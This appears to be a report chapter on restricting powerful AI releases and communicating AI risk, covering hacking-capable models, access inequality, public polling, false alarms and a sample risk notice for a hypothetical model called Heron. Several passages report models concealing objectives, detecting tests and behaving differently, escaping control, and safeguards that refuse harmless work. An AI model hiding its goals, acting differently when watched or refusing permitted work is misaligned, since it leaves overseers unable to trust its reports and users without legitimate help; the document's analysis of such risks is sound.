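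Discrimination can depend on instructions that the developer never sees. Testers could give Heron pairs of CVs that are identical except for a man's or woman's name, and find no difference in its ratings. An employer might then tell Heron to prefer applicants who have never taken a break from work. Heron would reject more mothers, even though it treated the names equally. Someone has to examine the employer's instructions and the results for real applicants to discover this.

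Job losses are even harder to measure in testing. A test might show that Heron translates contracts as accurately as a professional, but not whether translation agencies would dismiss staff or instead cut their prices and take on more work. That depends on their customers and on what competing models cost. Withholding Heron would not save many translators' jobs if the agencies could buy a similar model from another company.

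Governments and developers can still prepare for these harms before a release by deciding which records employers must keep, giving researchers access to data on how people use a chatbot, and naming someone with the power to change the product if the results are bad. Without these arrangements, a promise to monitor Heron after launch would achieve little.

### Which costs anyone has measured

The public waited nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5, then lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. There is no good estimate of what people would have done with either model in that time. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths may be true in general, but it is unproven in these cases. During the suspension, customers could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost only what Fable 5 could do beyond that model.

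The law firm Steptoe warned that a suspension like this one can also take away, without notice, a tool that a business relies on. A hospital that had built its appointment system around Fable 5 would have had to switch models overnight. Businesses can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready, but that takes time and money. Steptoe's warning is plausible, though the firm gave no figure for the losses.

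Safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 refuse many requests that were probably harmless, and the filter it added in June raised more false alarms during routine coding. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's checks could interrupt work unrelated to security. A chatbot user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running inside another company's software stops.

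Neither company has given a rate with these warnings, although this drawback would be one of the easiest to measure. The developers could ask independent experts to review a random sample of blocked requests, then publish the share that were harmless. Some safeguards also reduce privacy. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate attempts to get past its protections, and it admits that this has hurt its relations with customers.

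Access to Mythos Preview was unequal. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners after the June expansion, but Anthropic thinks "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need these tools (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). So at most about one in 500 of those likely to need such tools had them. Access also depended on nationality. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign partners had to wait longer.

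Those numbers overstate the inequality, because a repair to widely used software also protects people who never had access to the model. A clinic in Nairobi that updates Firefox gets the same 271 fixes as a bank in New York. But nobody will scan the clinic's own booking system unless someone there has a suitable model. No evidence yet shows whether organisations that Anthropic did not give access to suffered more criminal attacks, or more successful ones, as a result.

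Restricted access also gives a few companies great power. Anthropic chose its partners and set their security requirements. By November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in other people's software, and the company had reported fewer than one in seven to the maintainers. Some of the unreported ones are surely mistakes, but the list would still be very valuable to a spy or a criminal. Anthropic publishes coded fingerprints of many of its findings, which let outsiders check later that it has not altered them. Garrity found that the totals did not match, which is a reason to have someone independent inspect the records.

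Partners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also gained experience with a powerful model before smaller competitors could use it. This could strengthen companies that already dominate the industry, but nobody has yet shown that it has. A government could reduce the risk by having a public body choose the partners using published criteria, which the June order does not require.

### How long a restriction works

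Restricting a closed model becomes less useful as other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a hacking test, within about a month. But ten attempts by each model are too few to show that the two were equally good at hacking, and OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5 and block dangerous requests.

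Nobody can do that once people have downloaded an open-weight model. If Casper's estimate of a six-month lag is right, keeping Mythos 5 from the public in June gave defenders until about Christmas. Much weaker closed models could also do the tasks in the Amazon report, so Kimi K2.7's success with them doesn't show that open models had already caught up. The real lag in hacking could be longer or shorter than six months, because it depends on how well each model sustains a long attack against people trying to stop it.

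Whether six months is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Between May and November, the number of flaws Anthropic had reported that had no known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those reports are mistaken or describe trivial flaws. But a patch protects nobody until people install it, so even the 629 patched flaws may still be open on many computers.

In May, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. A team that learned of one such flaw in Heron's first week of restricted access could probably fix it within a month, but a few volunteers with 50 reports could not get through them in that time. Money to hire more people would help them much more than another month's delay.

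## How governments and companies tell the public about AI risk

If Heron's developer holds the model back because it is too good at hacking, customers will want to know why. Suppose Heron took over a simulated company network that nobody was defending in 4 of 10 attempts. The developer could announce that Heron might be able to shut down a hospital, or that it failed most attempts at a laboratory exercise. Both statements could be true, but the first would frighten people and the second would hardly interest them.

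The developer has to choose which risk to name, how to express its probability, how much detail from the tests to publish, and what to tell people to do. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who reviewed studies of disaster warnings in 1990, recommended that every warning cover the hazard, where and when it may strike, how people can protect themselves, and who is speaking.

### Public warnings in 2026

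On 16 September, Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. Asked how long they had to set up safeguards, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was already designing better AI. NDTV Profit reports that he made the one-year remark during the briefing, while Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports that he gave his warning as he was leaving.

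Hinton gave lawmakers a deadline for acting but didn't say how likely disaster was. The SBS News headline *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) turned this into a forecast that people would perhaps lose control of AI within a year. If Congress does nothing and AI is still under control in September 2027, the headline will have been wrong, but Hinton could still be right.

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus as warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the prospectus, Anthropic also acknowledges that its models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. It adds that some models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability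 to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

The passages that reporters quoted include no probability of extinction. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. AP reports that he sees a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", which could include a dictatorship or a war that most people survive. Readers of both articles can't tell which outcomes the 25% covers.

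The length of a company's risk section is a poor guide to how dangerous its technology is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and that Meta's had 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and few people expect quantum computers to cause a global catastrophe.

The table compares these statements with three others from the same months.

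| Statement | Danger | Odds or date | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, 7 August | Hacking of well-protected systems | "Cannot rule out" | OpenAI |
| Trump, 14 September | Takeover by AI is a "hoax" | None | Companies, voluntarily |
| Hinton, 16 September | AI that improves itself and escapes control | About a year left to act | Congress |
| Casper, October | An attack with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Credible within "a year or two" | Developers and governments |
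| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | Misuse, loss of control, extinction | None in the quoted passages | Investors, by deciding whether to buy |

Casper's statement is the easiest to check later, because he said what would count as a major attack. None of the five speakers told ordinary people what to do, and there is little they can do about a model that improves itself. But Casper also expected an open-weight model to match the best closed ones at hacking by around Christmas, and anyone who runs a clinic could prepare for that by installing updates and keeping an offline backup.

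### Which warnings move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to get the public to demand action. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Researchers wrote 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average. Forcing people to choose prevents them from rating everything as very important, a common problem in surveys about risk.

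Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups. The 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six topics. The low average for mental health came mostly from one odd message, in which someone described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore".

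Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise people over AI. One co-author works for Blue State, a campaigning agency, and another for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They all want stronger rules. They believe that extinction is a serious possibility and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. But Seismic's survey in June had already pointed towards jobs and relationships, so the result suited the strategy they were recommending.

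The test shows which messages people prefer, but nobody counted signatures or letters, so it doesn't show whether people acted on them. A message can rank last of six and still persuade many people. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a serious problem for any political campaign built on jobs.

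The fairly high score for weapons suggests that the contrast may be more between concrete and abstract dangers than between present and future ones. "Heron could help someone make nerve gas" describes a catastrophe, but one that people can picture.

### What the polls add

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

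There is no good evidence that the 64% reflects a jump after that month's warnings. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll had already found 71% saying "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In July 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down, in a poll commissioned by a think tank favouring caution and reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the small differences mean little. A Fox News survey from December 2025 is better evidence of change, with 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

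"Human control" is also ambiguous, since someone who tells a pollster it is important may be thinking of a machine takeover or of a job application that no person reads. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without supervision. People who prioritize present harms worry about these decisions.

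CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most people feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more feared that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Jobs also remain a very common worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

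These polls fit the finding about jobs, but events in Washington fit the larger argument less well. In early September, Jacob Coxon warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One of his former colleagues at Anthropic then put the odds of human extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Within days, dozens of members of Congress were promoting AI bills, and a policy adviser called the warning a "wake-up call" in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on very little, called for curbs on AI from the same stage, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

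So warnings of extinction can move politicians, at least. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that much of the reaction came from the Hugging Face breach, which gave an abstract fear its first concrete example. They could add that attention doesn't always lead to legislation. Senator Rand Paul blocked Senator John Kennedy's request for quick passage of a "kill switch" bill, according to SBS News, and by December Congress still hadn't agreed on the main points of a bill. They also argue that what matters is how high AI ranks among voters' concerns, since a person can think AI is moving too fast and still vote based on food prices.

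Their plan depends on anger over harm to children leading to compulsory testing, audits and liability, which could then be used against catastrophic risks too. They hope this will happen but admit that the anger may lead only to shallow measures like age limits. California's law on companion chatbots has so far been roughly that shallow, since it requires no outside testing. Speakers can still discuss both immediate and catastrophic risks, since Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not consistently reduce people's concern about immediate harms. Somebody should repeat the two-day message test to see whether the breach changed the ranking.

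### When a warning helps the company that gives it

Anthropic's prospectus is also a sales document. In it, the company claims a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and predicts that the market "will reward" reliable and secure AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*. Fear of AI makes a careful supplier more valuable. Many Americans already suspect AI companies of acting out of self-interest. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power.

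A company is unlikely to use its prospectus to boast about how dangerous its technology is. Companies list risks there partly because investors can sue over serious omissions, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The warnings could also deter buyers. After an earlier draft leaked, the analyst Trevor Noren said that small investors had "every reason to question that path", according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

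Readers can therefore give more weight to statements that are specific and embarrassing to the company making them. A company risks little by saying "AI could end humanity", because nobody can prove it false. It is harder to see how Anthropic gains by admitting that it may get worse at measuring its own models' alignment, or that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. Outside tests are even better evidence. The public had more reason to believe in Mythos Preview's hacking abilities after the UK's AI Security Institute measured them.

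### Warnings that don't come true

People who remember that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 can easily mock any later warning. If Heron's developer warns of attacks on hospitals and none happen, fewer people may listen next time.

Research on tornadoes gives some idea of how much false alarms weaken later warnings, since about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in places with more false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But in 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported on surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, in which a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people would take shelter. The surveys relied on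 people's own accounts of their behaviour, so they don't disprove the finding on deaths. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do some harm but don't make everyone ignore warnings.

Warnings about AI risk may work better if they state a probability. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, volunteers used forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but people followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the chance of freezing.

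These results only partly apply to AI. A single agency issues thousands of tornado warnings, and everybody knows within an hour whether a tornado came. Taking shelter also requires little time or effort. Warnings about AI come from rival companies, departing employees and politicians, often without a date, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. A probability for Heron would also be much less reliable than a probability of frost.

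A false alarm can do harm if people act on it. In 1976 the US government feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

Successful precautions look much like false alarms to the public. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored the year as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

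Testers can check whether a hacking risk was real even if no attack occurred. Suppose the AI model Heron finds a flaw in a hospital's booking system, and the hospital repairs it before the model's public release. Testers can keep a copy of the old system on an isolated network and have Heron attack both versions. If it breaks into only the old one, the danger was real and the repair worked, even though patients never noticed a problem. There is no equally safe way to test whether precautions prevented a pandemic.

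### Reassurance

Officials who play down a danger can lose credibility too. In 1990 Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger on camera to show that beef was safe despite "mad cow disease". In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. It has killed nearly 180 people in Britain. An official inquiry found that ministers had believed the risk was remote and had not lied, but that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake.

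The mistake is easy to repeat with AI. Trump's use of "hoax" is one example, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called fears of runaway AI a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. Both may believe what they said, and they may be right that alarm can also do harm, for example if patients refuse a useful diagnostic tool. But someone who has called a risk a "hoax" will struggle to change his position, as he would need to if models broke out of another test.

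Developers reassure people more quietly, by announcing that a model has passed its safety tests. Anthropic warns investors that models may detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Customers deciding whether to trust Heron with their payroll need that warning at least as much as investors do.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

The US government has good reasons to keep the contents of its hacking benchmark secret, since criminals could learn from them and future models could be trained on them. But it has also kept secret how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", so the public can't tell whether officials are being careless, overcautious or unfair to one company. According to WLRN, the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the evidence stayed secret,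 the public couldn't check whether the risk justified the suspension.

Secrecy also slows research, which is partly why Casper was less certain about biology than about hacking when he spoke to the Harvard Gazette. Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011, after two laboratories altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. In March 2012, after reading revised papers, the board supported publication. People still disagree about whether that was wise, but they could debate it at the time because they knew what the scientists had done and why the board was worried.

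AI testers can publish their results without explaining how to carry out an attack, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview's scores. The details of a software flaw often need to stay secret only for a while. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before it publishes the details. Working instructions for a pathogen should stay secret permanently, because people's vulnerability to it can't be patched like a software flaw.

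Even a bare score could help a spy choose which model to steal. The government could delay publishing the score until the developer had improved its security. It could also let an independent inspector with a security clearance read everything and announce whether the published summary was fair. The public would still have to trust the inspector, but the inspector would have neither built the model nor made the decision.

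### A notice for Heron

A public notice of a restricted release should let a hospital manager, a parent and a sceptical journalist each find what they need. The table gives an example with invented figures.

| The notice should cover | Example |
|---|---|
| What the developer is withholding | Advanced hacking functions; the public gets the chatbot and the photo editor |
| Who decided, and who has access | The developer decided; 60 hospitals, banks and software makers have access under published criteria |
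| What testers found | Heron took over an undefended simulated network in 4 of 10 attempts; a government institute repeated the test |
| What nobody knows | Whether Heron could defeat a well-defended network |
| How likely harm is | Without the restriction, testers see a 5% to 30% chance that criminals use Heron to close a hospital within a year |
| Other harms | The photo editor refused 996 of 1,000 requests to undress someone; nobody has tested whether teenagers come to depend on the chatbot |
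| What the notice leaves out | The steps of the attack; an independent inspector has read the full results |
| What people can do | Install the listed updates by 1 March; report problems to a named office |
| When the decision ends | A review on 1 April, with the test results that would lead the developer to lift or extend the restriction |

Many people will read nothing else about Heron, so the row on other harms should give plain numbers. Even with a refusal rate of 99.6%, about 4,000 of every million such requests would succeed. The parents of a girl in one of those pictures should be able to find in the same notice where to report it and how quickly the developer will respond.

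The range of 5% to 30% will annoy people who want one number, but it is better than "cannot rule out", which would be just as true of a one in a million chance. The developer should name the event and the period each time it repeats the figure, so that nobody can misquote it as the chance that Heron destroys humanity.

The developer should publish an update on 1 April even if nothing has happened. The update could report how many of the 60 organisations have repaired their systems and whether Heron can still break into them.
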